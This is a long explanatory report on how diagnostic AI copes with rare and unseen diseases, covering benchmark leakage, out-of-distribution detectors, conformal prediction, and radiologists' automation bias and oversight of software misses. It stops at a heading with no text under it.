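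Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, used older and newer versions of HPO to test programs that rank diseases by how well their symptoms match the patient's. The test covered 991 cases from 154 publications. Each case scored 1 if the right disease came first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. The main program averaged 0.26 with versions from just before HPO first cited the patient's report and 0.84 with versions from just after. When the team kept the newer version but deleted every entry that cited the report, the average fell to 0.05.

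The last figure makes the programs look worse than they are. The deletion also removed symptoms that other publications supported, and other candidate diseases had gained entries in the meantime. On a slightly smaller set of cases, the team deleted only entries with no source besides the report, and the effect of the report was 0.37 instead of 0.79. That effect is still large, and general growth of the catalogue doesn't explain it, because adding unrelated papers from the same period changed the score by only 0.002. Two other ranking programs showed the same pattern.

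The test covered programs that match symptoms, not language models, and the team deliberately chose cases whose reports HPO had cited, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. But the cases came from the Phenopacket Store, a public collection that also supplied 873 of the 1,243 cases in the liteOdyssey study. liteOdyssey can search research papers and look up links between symptoms and genes, so without safeguards it could find the published report of the case it is being tested on.

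GPT-5.4 probably hadn't memorised most of the obscure cases, since it got only 11% of them right on its own. Its score rose to 61% once it could search, which could be because it researched the cases well or because it found the patients' own published reports. liteOdyssey's much smaller gain on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network fits both explanations, because those patients were harder to diagnose and their private records were less likely to match a published case. Testers could distinguish between the explanations by blocking each patient's own report and everything derived from it during the test, or by using patients whose cases nobody has published.

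A doctor using such a system has no reason to block any source, and a new patient may well resemble someone in an old report. The problem arises when researchers test the system on patients whose own reports it can find, then use the results to estimate how it will do on patients who don't have one.

### What makes an unseen condition easier or harder

Similarity to a known disease helps a model detect an unseen one. Tuberculosis, for example, shares many signs with other lung infections. The liver model that Hou and colleagues tested did well when other liver cancers remained in its training data. In the 2026 CXR-LT competition, the familiar findings included kyphosis, a forward curve of the spine, and emphysema, which often occurs with bullae. Goitre had no obvious connection to any of the familiar findings, yet the winner scored 0.62 on it, while the next two entries scored 0.18 and 0.09.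 A model's earlier training can therefore matter more than the list of findings it was given.

The same similarity makes it harder to name the disease. MedCLIP confused an injured liver with an injured bowel, and the Google model confused COVID-19 with other lung disease. If the unseen condition resembles normal anatomy, as a fused kidney does, the model may not detect it. Such conditions are the most dangerous for software that clears normal scans.

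The studies differ on whether larger models do better. In the anatomy test, the smallest Qwen3-VL model got 25% of the unusual images right and the largest, with over 100 times as many parameters, got 26%. On rare-disease diagnosis in MMRareBench, a small model from the same family scored 39 and the largest scored 58. The results probably differ because larger models have learned more facts about rare diseases, which helps with a written history but doesn't stop them from reporting two kidneys when the image shows one.

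Medical training has mixed effects too. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, scored 26 percentage points higher than the general model on ordinary anatomy but 4 points lower on unusual anatomy. In MMRareBench, the best medical model came within about 6 points of the best general-purpose open model on diagnosis but trailed it by 29 points on questions that required comparing several images. Ning and colleagues suggest that medical training uses up a small model's capacity on common patterns, though the medical models were also much smaller than the general-purpose one.

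Newer models have done better on written cases. In MMRareBench, GPT-4o scored 62.5 on diagnosis and GPT-5 scored 75.9, while Google's Flash models rose from 62.2 to 76.6 between versions 2.5 and 3. Newer models may have been trained on more of the case reports, which would explain some of the gain. An earlier study of patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whose records are private, found that GPT-4o gave the exact diagnosis in 13% of 90 cases, compared with the physicians' estimate of 27% for GPT-5.3 alone. The patients were different, but this suggests that memorised reports don't explain all of the improvement. The anatomy test included no model newer than 2025, so its results may understate what current models can do.

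## Whether a model can tell that a case is unfamiliar

A model that could recognise an unfamiliar disease could refer the patient to a clinician instead of trying to diagnose it. Existing methods are good at detecting images of the wrong body part, and the best can also detect images from a new scanner. They are much worse at detecting ordinary images of an unknown disease, and some of the highest published scores come from tests that mix these problems.

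Out-of-distribution detection scores each case by how far it differs from the model's training data. The software refers any case that scores above a threshold. The detector has its own sensitivity (the share of unfamiliar cases it flags), specificity (the share of familiar cases it lets through) and AUC.

### Odd images and unknown diseases

Diagnostic software sometimes receives the wrong kind of image by accident. In eye screening, photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can get mixed in with photographs of the retina, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). These are easy to detect because almost everything about them differs from the training images. Images from a new scanner are less obviously different, but the scanner can change the contrast or texture of the whole image, and a detector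 can pick up such widespread changes.

An unknown disease may change only a small part of an otherwise ordinary image. Images of healthy people often differ from one another by more than this, and a detector has to ignore those differences.

A network trained to recognise certain diseases keeps the information that helps with them and may discard the rest, which makes unfamiliar cases harder to detect. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a model to identify surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, then tested whether detectors could flag frames with a moderate amount of smoke. The detector that did best across all their tests had an AUC of 0.46 on these frames, slightly worse than guessing. The smoke was often away from the instruments, in parts of the picture that had little effect on the model's output. A model trained on lung diseases could lose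 information about an unusual rib in the same way.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. A diagnostic model that chooses one disease from a list first calculates a raw score z for each disease, then converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of disease k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

If the highest probability is low, the detector flags the case. This assumes the model is less confident about unfamiliar cases, which is often wrong. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the listed diseases, so a patient with an unlisted disease still gets a listed diagnosis, sometimes with high confidence. In the surgery test, the model's average confidence when it labelled something a "grasper" was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments.

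Another method, energy, uses the total size of the raw scores. In its simplest form the formula is

energy = −ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

and a higher energy means a less familiar case. Suppose three diseases have raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 on one X-ray, and 2, −4 and −5 on another. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the highest probability is 99.7% for both X-rays. The energy is −8 for one and −2 for the other, so this method would treat the second X-ray as less familiar.

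The Mahalanobis distance ignores the disease scores and uses the network's features, the numbers with which it represents an image internally. For each known disease, developers calculate the average features μ and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new image with features f is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest disease. If the features vary independently, the formula measures each difference in standard deviations and combines them as Pythagoras' theorem does. An image that is 3 standard deviations from the average on one feature and 4 on another has a distance of 5. The method needs enough cases to estimate Σ, which for 512 features has more than 130,000 different entries.

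The last of the four, reconstruction error, does not require a list of diseases. Developers train a network to compress images of healthy people into a small set of numbers and rebuild the images from those numbers. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If an image shows a brain tumour, the network should fill the area with something like healthy tissue, which leaves a large error there. In practice it may rebuild the tumour quite well, or make errors on healthy detail.

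Lesions can also be detected largely by their brightness. *MIRTO* (2026), which proposes stricter tests for methods that learn from healthy brain MRI, cites a finding that marking the bright areas on one common type of scan outlined lesions better than several trained models did. It also warns that researchers often choose the threshold using the test patients themselves, which makes a detector look better than it would be on new patients.

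### Skin conditions left out of training

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, is an early test on unknown diseases alone. It used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six ordinary photographs. The 26 most common conditions counted as familiar. The other 199 had fewer than 100 cases each, and the team divided them into three groups, with 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test, so no rare condition in the test had appeared in the labelled training data.

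The familiar and unfamiliar cases came from the same dataset, so little besides the disease could help a detector tell them apart. The table shows how well five methods separated the 65 unseen conditions from the 26 common ones.

| Method | Rare conditions in training | AUC | Common cases flagged when the method catches 95% of unseen ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.68 | 90% |
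| Highest class probability | 0 | 0.72 | 81% |
| One "unfamiliar" category | 68 | 0.76 | 72% |
| A category for each rare condition | 68 | 0.79 | 66% |
| Five models combined | 68 | 0.83 | 61% |

Mahalanobis distance did worst, probably because many conditions had too few cases to estimate Σ well. The biggest improvement came from training on other rare conditions. The team gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own category and added up their probabilities to get the unfamiliarity score. An unseen condition could get a high total without closely matching any one of them. The AUC rose from 0.73 with 17 rare conditions in training to 0.77 with 34 and 0.79 with all 68, so more rare conditions might have helped further.

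Even the best version would have had to refer most of the common cases to catch 95% of the unseen ones. It did better on conditions that could kill or permanently harm a patient, with an AUC of 0.89, although there were only 64 such cases. Two of its five models were also trained on a separate set of 271,433 unlabelled skin photographs, which may have included some of the 65 test conditions, so some of those conditions may not have been unseen.

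Guha Roy and colleagues also looked for the detector's best threshold by assigning a penalty of 1 to each wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to each unnecessary referral of a common condition. The total penalty was lowest when the detector caught 92% of unseen conditions. But unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, while rare conditions made up only about a fifth of the original dataset. If unseen conditions were less common, unnecessary referrals would account for more of the total penalty, and the detector would catch a smaller share of unseen conditions at the best threshold.

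### New disease or new scanner

Many later tests take familiar and unfamiliar cases from different hospitals, so a detector can score well by recognising the hospital's equipment. Gutbrod and colleagues made it possible to measure this when they compared 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. For the slides, they used a model that had learned to tell dividing cells from lookalikes in one type of human tumour. The other slides came from a different scanner, a different type of tumour, or both.

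| Detector (AUC) | New scanner, same tumour type | New tumour type, same scanner and hospital | New tumour type, species, scanner and hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Energy | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The all-layer version of Mahalanobis distance scores almost perfectly when the scanner changes, but less well when it stays the same. It uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and these change with the equipment. A hospital that saw only the last column might expect the detector to catch new tumours, but most of that score could come from the change of scanner.

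The brain scans have the same problem. The model had learned to tell healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease, and the all-layer detector flagged stroke patients from another collection with an AUC of 0.98. But it also flagged people from the original collection who differed only in being scanned on an older machine, with an AUC of 1.00. The stroke result is therefore weak evidence that it could detect a stroke on a familiar machine.

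Averaged over the three types of image, the all-layer detector had an AUC of 0.96 on the harder kinds of unfamiliar data. The two methods that rely on the model's outputs, highest class probability and energy, had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.49, about the same as guessing. The 0.96 overstates how well the detector would work in a hospital, because the researchers set the weight of each layer using other examples from the same unfamiliar datasets, and a hospital has no such examples of a disease it has never encountered.

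Newer benchmarks separate the two problems more carefully. *CLASP* (2026) describes a chest X-ray test in which the familiar cases are normal chests and pneumonia. Adult X-rays with other findings represent unknown diseases, children's X-rays represent a change of patient, and everyday photographs represent unrelated images. The pneumonia images and the ones with other findings largely share a source, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the hospital but meant that the test's designers had to remove duplicates. The brain test in *CLASP* is less careful, because it compares healthy people from one collection with brain tumour patients from another.

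### Keeping the anomalies secret

If developers know which anomalies a test contains, they can build a detector for those anomalies and present it as general. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), a competition that began in 2020, was designed to prevent this. Entrants get scans without apparent abnormalities and submit software that the organisers run on secret test scans. In 2020, entrants got 800 brain MRIs and 550 abdominal CTs, and before the deadline they got results only for a few simple examples, such as a scan with a sphere pasted into it.

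*MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) reported on the eight valid entries. The secret test included real abnormalities, but the organisers made most of the anomalies, for example by blurring a scan, removing slices, adding a tumour or inserting a picture of a gorilla. The winning team copied patches from one person's scan, blended them into another's and trained its network to find them. The network's average precision for whole scans was 0.96 on brains and 0.87 on abdomens. The organisers kept the share of abnormal scans secret, so outsiders can't work out what guessing would have scored.

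Damaged scans were the easiest to detect. For some kinds of damage, the best entries found 95% of the anomalies without flagging any normal scans, but hospital staff would notice most of these anomalies anyway. For most local anomalies and real medical conditions, finding 95% would have meant inspecting more than half of the scans. Performance also varied so much between anomalies that Zimmerer and colleagues couldn't recommend any of the methods for general clinical use.

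Keeping a test set secret doesn't make it representative. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes the entry that won in 2022, which had also trained on artificial anomalies. For *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), the runners-up rebuilt that entry and ran it on their own benchmark, which used a different set of anomalies. Its AUC on CT scans was 0.56, little better than guessing. The runners-up had an interest in this result because they were comparing the entry with their own method, a much simpler one that used the distribution of brightness values in a scan and no neural network.

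The organisers later added more anomalies that matter to doctors. In their plan for *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, they wrote that detection of medical conditions had improved since the early editions but was still far from useful in a clinic.

### Doubt in language models

A model that writes free text can answer that a case fits nothing it knows, because it isn't restricted to a fixed list of answers. Models seem to do this too rarely. In the anatomy test by Mayer and colleagues, leading models seldom answered "Unsure" even though they got most of the unusual images wrong, but this is only indirect evidence of how models handle unfamiliar diseases.

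Direct evidence is harder to get because researchers usually don't know which diseases were in a language model's training data. Instead, they test rare diseases and assume that the model knows little about them. A confident answer about a rare disease could therefore be justified, or the model could have failed to express doubt, and researchers can only tell which by checking the answer against the correct diagnosis. A useful test would measure how often a model expresses doubt when it is wrong about a rare disease and how often it does so when it is right about a common one. Both measurements are needed because a model that added "this could be something rare" to every answer would do well on the first, even though its warnings would be useless.

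Another approach uses vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These models represent pictures and words as comparable sets of features, so a detector can check how well an X-ray matches the names of the known diagnoses and flag it if none fits. *CLASP* does this with two medical vision-language models, without retraining them. The method still depends on the disease affecting the image's features, and a disease that looks like pneumonia will match the word "pneumonia".

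### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. For a 90% guarantee, developers could take 99 patients with known diagnoses and, for each, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. The 90th lowest result is the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

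If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model produces larger sets.

A new disease violates the assumption behind the counting. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a low probability in every patient with the disease, their results all rank near the top, and the sets miss the diagnosis far more than 10% of the time. When the model is confident in a wrong diagnosis, the set contains only that diagnosis, which is the result a doctor would find most reassuring.

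The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Suppose 0.5% of patients have an unlisted disease, which the sets can never include. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 90% of the other patients, they include it for 89.6% of patients overall. A hospital that audited a few hundred cases would not notice the difference.

Developers can apply the same counting to an unfamiliarity score. Setting the threshold so that 90% of familiar patients score below it guarantees a specificity of about 90%, as long as the population of familiar patients stays the same. This limits unnecessary referrals but doesn't guarantee any level of sensitivity, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar cases.

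### Why no detector can catch every unknown disease

Any useful detector has to accept some images as familiar, and an unfamiliar disease could produce only images that look like those. Better training can't rule this out if the detector learns only from familiar cases. In the extreme case, a new infection could look exactly like ordinary pneumonia on an X-ray.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues called detection learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest its type of model could achieve as the number of familiar training cases grows, whatever the unfamiliar cases are. They proved that no method can meet this standard without restrictions on what the unfamiliar cases may look like. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), includes a simplified case in which familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap.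 Detection is learnable in that case, but the model has to be flexible enough to represent practically every possible rule for sorting the images.

These results concern the worst case, such as a disease that looks healthy on a scan, and real diseases need not be like that. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory "highly pessimistic" and point out that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that detection becomes possible in several of the settings the theory had ruled out if the standard is weakened to let the number of training cases needed differ from one problem to another. That standard is hard for a hospital to use because nobody could say in advance how many cases are enough for a disease nobody has described.

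### What a detector would do in a hospital

Suppose a hospital network reads 100,000 scans, 500 of which show conditions unfamiliar to its model. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would produce these results:

| | Unfamiliar condition | Familiar case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 400 | 9,950 | 10,350 |
| Not referred | 100 | 89,550 | 89,650 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

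About 1 in 26 of the referred scans would show an unfamiliar condition. Referral could still be worthwhile, because clinicians would read only about a tenth of the scans, and the share showing unfamiliar conditions would fall from 0.5% of all scans to 0.11% of those not referred. But clinicians who find nothing unusual in 25 of every 26 referrals may stop looking carefully. For half of the referrals to show unfamiliar conditions at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 99.6%.

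Published detectors perform well below the level assumed here on unknown diseases. If the detector performed like Google's best skin model at its 95% setting, it would catch 475 of the 500 unfamiliar conditions but would also refer more than 61,000 familiar scans. That would leave the model handling about 38% of the work.

The 80% in the example is also an average over the unfamiliar conditions the developers tested. They had to choose those conditions and find cases of them, so the evidence for the detector has the same gap as the evidence for the diagnostic model. Testing a detector is easier in one respect, because developers can pool many rare conditions and don't need 60 cases of each to estimate the average. Google's test had 937 cases of 65 unseen conditions, about 14 per condition. That is enough to compare detectors, but missing every case of a condition with 14 cases would lower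 a detector's overall sensitivity by only 1.5 percentage points. To support a claim about one disease, developers would still need 60 cases of it.

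## Whether clinicians catch what the model misses

Experienced radiologists recognise many difficult conditions that models get wrong, but they do worse when software gives them a wrong answer or fails to flag a disease. Very few experiments have measured whether they find diseases that the software was never meant to detect.

### How accurate clinicians are on their own

Doctors often take a long time to diagnose a rare disease, as they did with the patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. The delay can have many causes. A family doctor may not order a scan, a radiologist may overlook the sign on a scan, or nobody may have described the disease yet. The length of the delay therefore doesn't show how often radiologists would recognise the disease if they had the right image.

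In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) showed 50 difficult images (X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans) to four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models, and asked for the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

The cases were hard but not necessarily rare. The two radiologists who chose them kept only diagnoses that both had encountered in the previous five years, and one of the answers was acute appendicitis. They also left out cases that needed laboratory results or a second type of scan. These choices probably helped the human readers, so 83% is likely too high for diseases that most radiologists have never seen.

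The models soon improved. In November 2025 Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the model scored 51% on the same cases, and averaged 57% over three runs through its developer interface. The claim that it beat the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The original paper also gives the trainees' scores by type of image (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays), which average about 56%, not 45%.

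A second version of the test, released in 2026, has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so confident mistakes account for much of its lower score. Scores rose quickly in 2025, so the newest models may have closed this gap too.

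The protection that referral offers depends on who receives the case. An experienced radiologist who doesn't recognise a disease can ask a colleague or order another test. A hospital where trainees read the referred scans at night would have much less protection. The clinician's second opinion may also come partly from another model. Datta and colleagues surveyed ten trainees and radiologists and found widespread use of consumer AI apps for difficult cases.

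### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers simulated a new AI product that suggested a rating for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

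| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so the drop doesn't measure the harm compared with reading alone. A real product would also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but that might make readers less alert to its errors.

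A model is more likely to leave an uncovered disease unflagged than to give it a wrong rating. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on such misses, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less. The software was supposed to find cancer, so the readers had some reason to trust it. A radiologist who remembered that the software didn't cover a disease might search for it more carefully.

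Clinicians may not think much about what a tool misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, in the brain. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers went along with 70% of the AI's misses. This doesn't prove that the AI caused their mistakes. The readers' AUC was only 0.69 without the AI, compared with 0.90 with it, so they might have missed many of the same abnormalities anyway.

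Some doctors are more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a person did), because the AI raised more false alarms.

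### How radiologists combine a prediction with their own judgement

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, which seems to contradict Dratsch. In their experiment, radiologists read cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient. The context improved their performance, but on average the predictions didn't. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, even though both could depend on the same shadow in the image.

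The two findings are compatible, because a reader could ignore a lot of good advice and still follow some bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up readers' trust and then measured their performance when the suggestions were wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues studied how readers used predictions on average.

When a disease isn't on the software's list of conditions, an all-clear may provide no evidence against it. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a faint shadow is disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The software misses 9% of the conditions on its list and clears 90% of patients who have none of them. If the suspected disease is on the list, an all-clear divides the odds by ten (0.09 ÷ 0.90 = 0.1), making them 1 to 40, a chance of about 2%. If the disease isn't on the list and doesn't affect the software's output, the chance is still 20%. A radiologist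 who forgot this difference could dismiss a suspicion that warranted a CT scan.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded in the 2023 version of their paper that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, it is usually better to give each case either to a human or to AI than to an AI-assisted human. Following that advice requires knowing which cases the AI handles well, and nobody knows this for a disease without test cases.

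### Six signs better and six worse

AI help can improve the reading of some findings and worsen others. In Guo, Zhou and colleagues' *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024), 111 radiologists in a competition in China read 50 chest X-rays alone and then a different 50 with software that marked suspected abnormalities. With the software, their average score rose from 597 to 619 out of 700, or 22 fewer errors, and their reading time fell by 41%.

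The reported AUC improved for six of the 14 categories, including masses (0.951 to 1.000) and consolidation (0.904 to 0.982). It fell for another six and stayed the same for two.

| Sign | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Rare in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity in the lung | 0.963 | 0.847 | Yes |
| Thickened lining of the lung | 0.957 | 0.895 | Yes |
| Nodule | 0.923 | 0.881 | No |
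| Calcification | 0.933 | 0.915 | Yes |
| Calcified aorta | 0.993 | 0.981 | Yes |
| Rib fracture | 0.987 | 0.980 | Yes |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Air under the diaphragm | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |

Guo and colleagues infer that the software did worse on five of the signs because its training data had few examples of them. If so, a tool could make doctors worse at recognizing the findings that are rarest in its training data. But nodules were not rare in the training data, and the software scored perfectly on two signs that were rare.

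The experiment is also too weak to settle the question. Each half may have had only about five cases of some signs, and the two halves used different X-rays. One table labels the figures "AI" and "Radiologists", but the text describes them as radiologists with and without AI. If the table is correct, the drops in the figures show where the software did worse than the radiologists, not that it misled them.

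### Findings outside the tool's list

All 14 categories in the competition were on the software's list. Few studies also record unlisted findings. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* includes some, such as hiatal hernia and widening of the space between the lungs, and names two earlier studies that did the same. But it assesses the software's diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether a doctor using the software would notice the unlisted findings.

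Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) came closest to directly testing whether clinicians catch what the model misses, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. Sixteen readers interpreted 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial lung nodule added and once without. Half of the X-rays also had some other abnormality. Whenever the nodule was present, a simulated computer prompt pointed only to it. The readers' AUC for the other abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it.

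Radiologists call this effect *satisfaction of search*, in which a reader who has found one abnormality becomes less likely to report another. The prompt probably didn't cause it, since the loss was about the same as in an earlier experiment without prompts. But a tool that was perfect at its own task didn't prevent the loss on findings outside that task. The effect may have changed since. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski added nodules without any prompts, and accuracy on the other abnormalities didn't fall, though readers became more reluctant to report them.

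Radiologists can be more likely to miss an abnormality when their task is narrow than when the scan contains a second abnormality. In *The invisible breast cancer*, 50 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, and 66% missed a 9.1 cm breast mass on the last scan. In a second group of 30, who were looking for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The study involved no software, and radiologists using an AI tool are still instructed to read the whole scan. But a tool that marks only nodules could lead a hurried reader to look only for nodules.

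*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists through 18,680 chest X-rays in routine work. When the software found no abnormality, they spent an average of 10.8 seconds on the image if they could see that result and 13.1 seconds if they couldn't. On flagged images, the time hardly changed. If the software didn't flag an X-ray showing a disease missing from its reference data, that X-ray would be among the images read more quickly. The reading times don't show whether the radiologists missed more, and much of the time saved could have come from images that really were normal.

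In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) had two specialists read 249 of these videos, one using AI and one without it. Sensitivity for eight types of lesion was 98.8% with AI and 86.4% without. With AI on, the readers watched the whole video but recorded no lesions that the software hadn't boxed.

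That could mean the readers had stopped searching for themselves. It could also mean there was little left to find, because the software drew nearly 1,500 boxes per video and 63% of them were false alarms. The results can't show which explanation applies to lesions outside the eight types, since the readers weren't asked to record any.

### Drafted reports

Newer software drafts a report for the radiologist to edit. If the draft leaves out a disease, the radiologist has to notice that it is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites the closest measurement, from a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. A radiologist can also check the draft against the image, so the rate for scans could be much higher.

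Trials of drafted reports have mostly measured speed and acceptance. In a trial described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 22 radiologists read nearly 12,000 chest X-rays, and AI help cut the average time from 189 to 160 seconds. In another study, thoracic radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 drafts unchanged. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist interviewed in the RSNA article, warned that these models still struggle with some rare and subtle findings and fill the gap with invented statements. For CT, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that drafts cut reading time from 26 to 13 minutes. The radiologists said they hadn't missed any findings in their own reading, but the researchers didn't test diagnostic accuracy.

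Reviewers' acceptance of a report is a poor measure of its accuracy, because a rare disease that they also overlooked wouldn't count against it. In a chest X-ray study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted AI drafts in 70.5% of ratings and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. They judged the two nearly equal in completeness, with findings missing in 18.5% of ratings for the drafts and 17.8% for the radiologists' reports.

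### Whether longer lists help

A tool that covers many findings can remind a tired doctor to look at the bones or the upper abdomen. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 24 doctors read chest X-rays with and without a tool covering a wide range of abnormalities. With the tool, their sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 85.6% and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%. Every doctor's AUC improved. This is good evidence that help across many categories doesn't have to make doctors careless about the rest of the image, but the researchers scored only the categories the tool covers.

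A long list of findings can also help with a disease that isn't on it if the list includes one of the disease's signs, as with aortic dissection in the program that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested. But a reader may trust a list of 182 findings more than a list of 11 and assume that anything missing from the longer list matters little.

### Reading every case or only the referred ones

A clinician who reads every case alongside the AI output can, in principle, catch any visible disease, including one the software has no label for, but may search less carefully with the output there. A clinician who sees only the cases the software refers may read those with full attention, but can't catch disease in the cases it clears. The clinician will learn of those misses only if a patient comes back or someone audits the cleared scans.

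Which arrangement finds more patients with an uncovered disease depends on three numbers. Let s be the share a clinician finds when reading alone, a the share found when reading with software that doesn't flag the disease, and r the share of these patients whom the software refers. Reading everything finds a. Referral finds r × s, assuming that clinicians read referred cases as well as they would alone, so it is better when

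r × s > a, or equivalently r > a / s

If a missing flag did as much harm as in the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie described, s would be 71% and a would be 39%. Referral would then find more patients if the software referred more than 55% of them. If a missing flag lowered detection only to 65%, the software would have to refer 92%. Nobody knows a or r for most uncovered diseases, but the choice depends on both, so evidence on detectors alone can't settle it.

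The two arrangements can also overlap. Oxipit's ChestLink labels findings on the X-rays it refers, so a radiologist may receive an unfamiliar case that already has a familiar but misleading label. Hiding the labels until the radiologist has written down a first impression could reduce that problem, but would lose some of the time saved.

### Workload and lost practice

Radiologists with too many scans already miss things. Software that saves them time could help them catch more diseases, including ones it doesn't cover, depending on how they use that time. In the study of 18,680 X-rays, radiologists read unflagged images faster but didn't spend longer on flagged ones. A hospital that then gives each radiologist more scans would use up the time saved.

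Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. The Decoder describes a 2025 observational study in Poland of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopy. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. Other changes over the same period might explain part of the fall, and the finding may not apply to radiology. But a clinician looking for a disease the software doesn't cover gets no help from it, much like these doctors when they worked without AI.

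If software clears most normal scans and refers the rest to radiologists, trainees will see fewer normal ones and may learn less about how much healthy people vary. A radiologist who doesn't know the name of a rare disease relies on that knowledge to notice that something is wrong.

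## Whether monitoring after release finds failures on rare conditions

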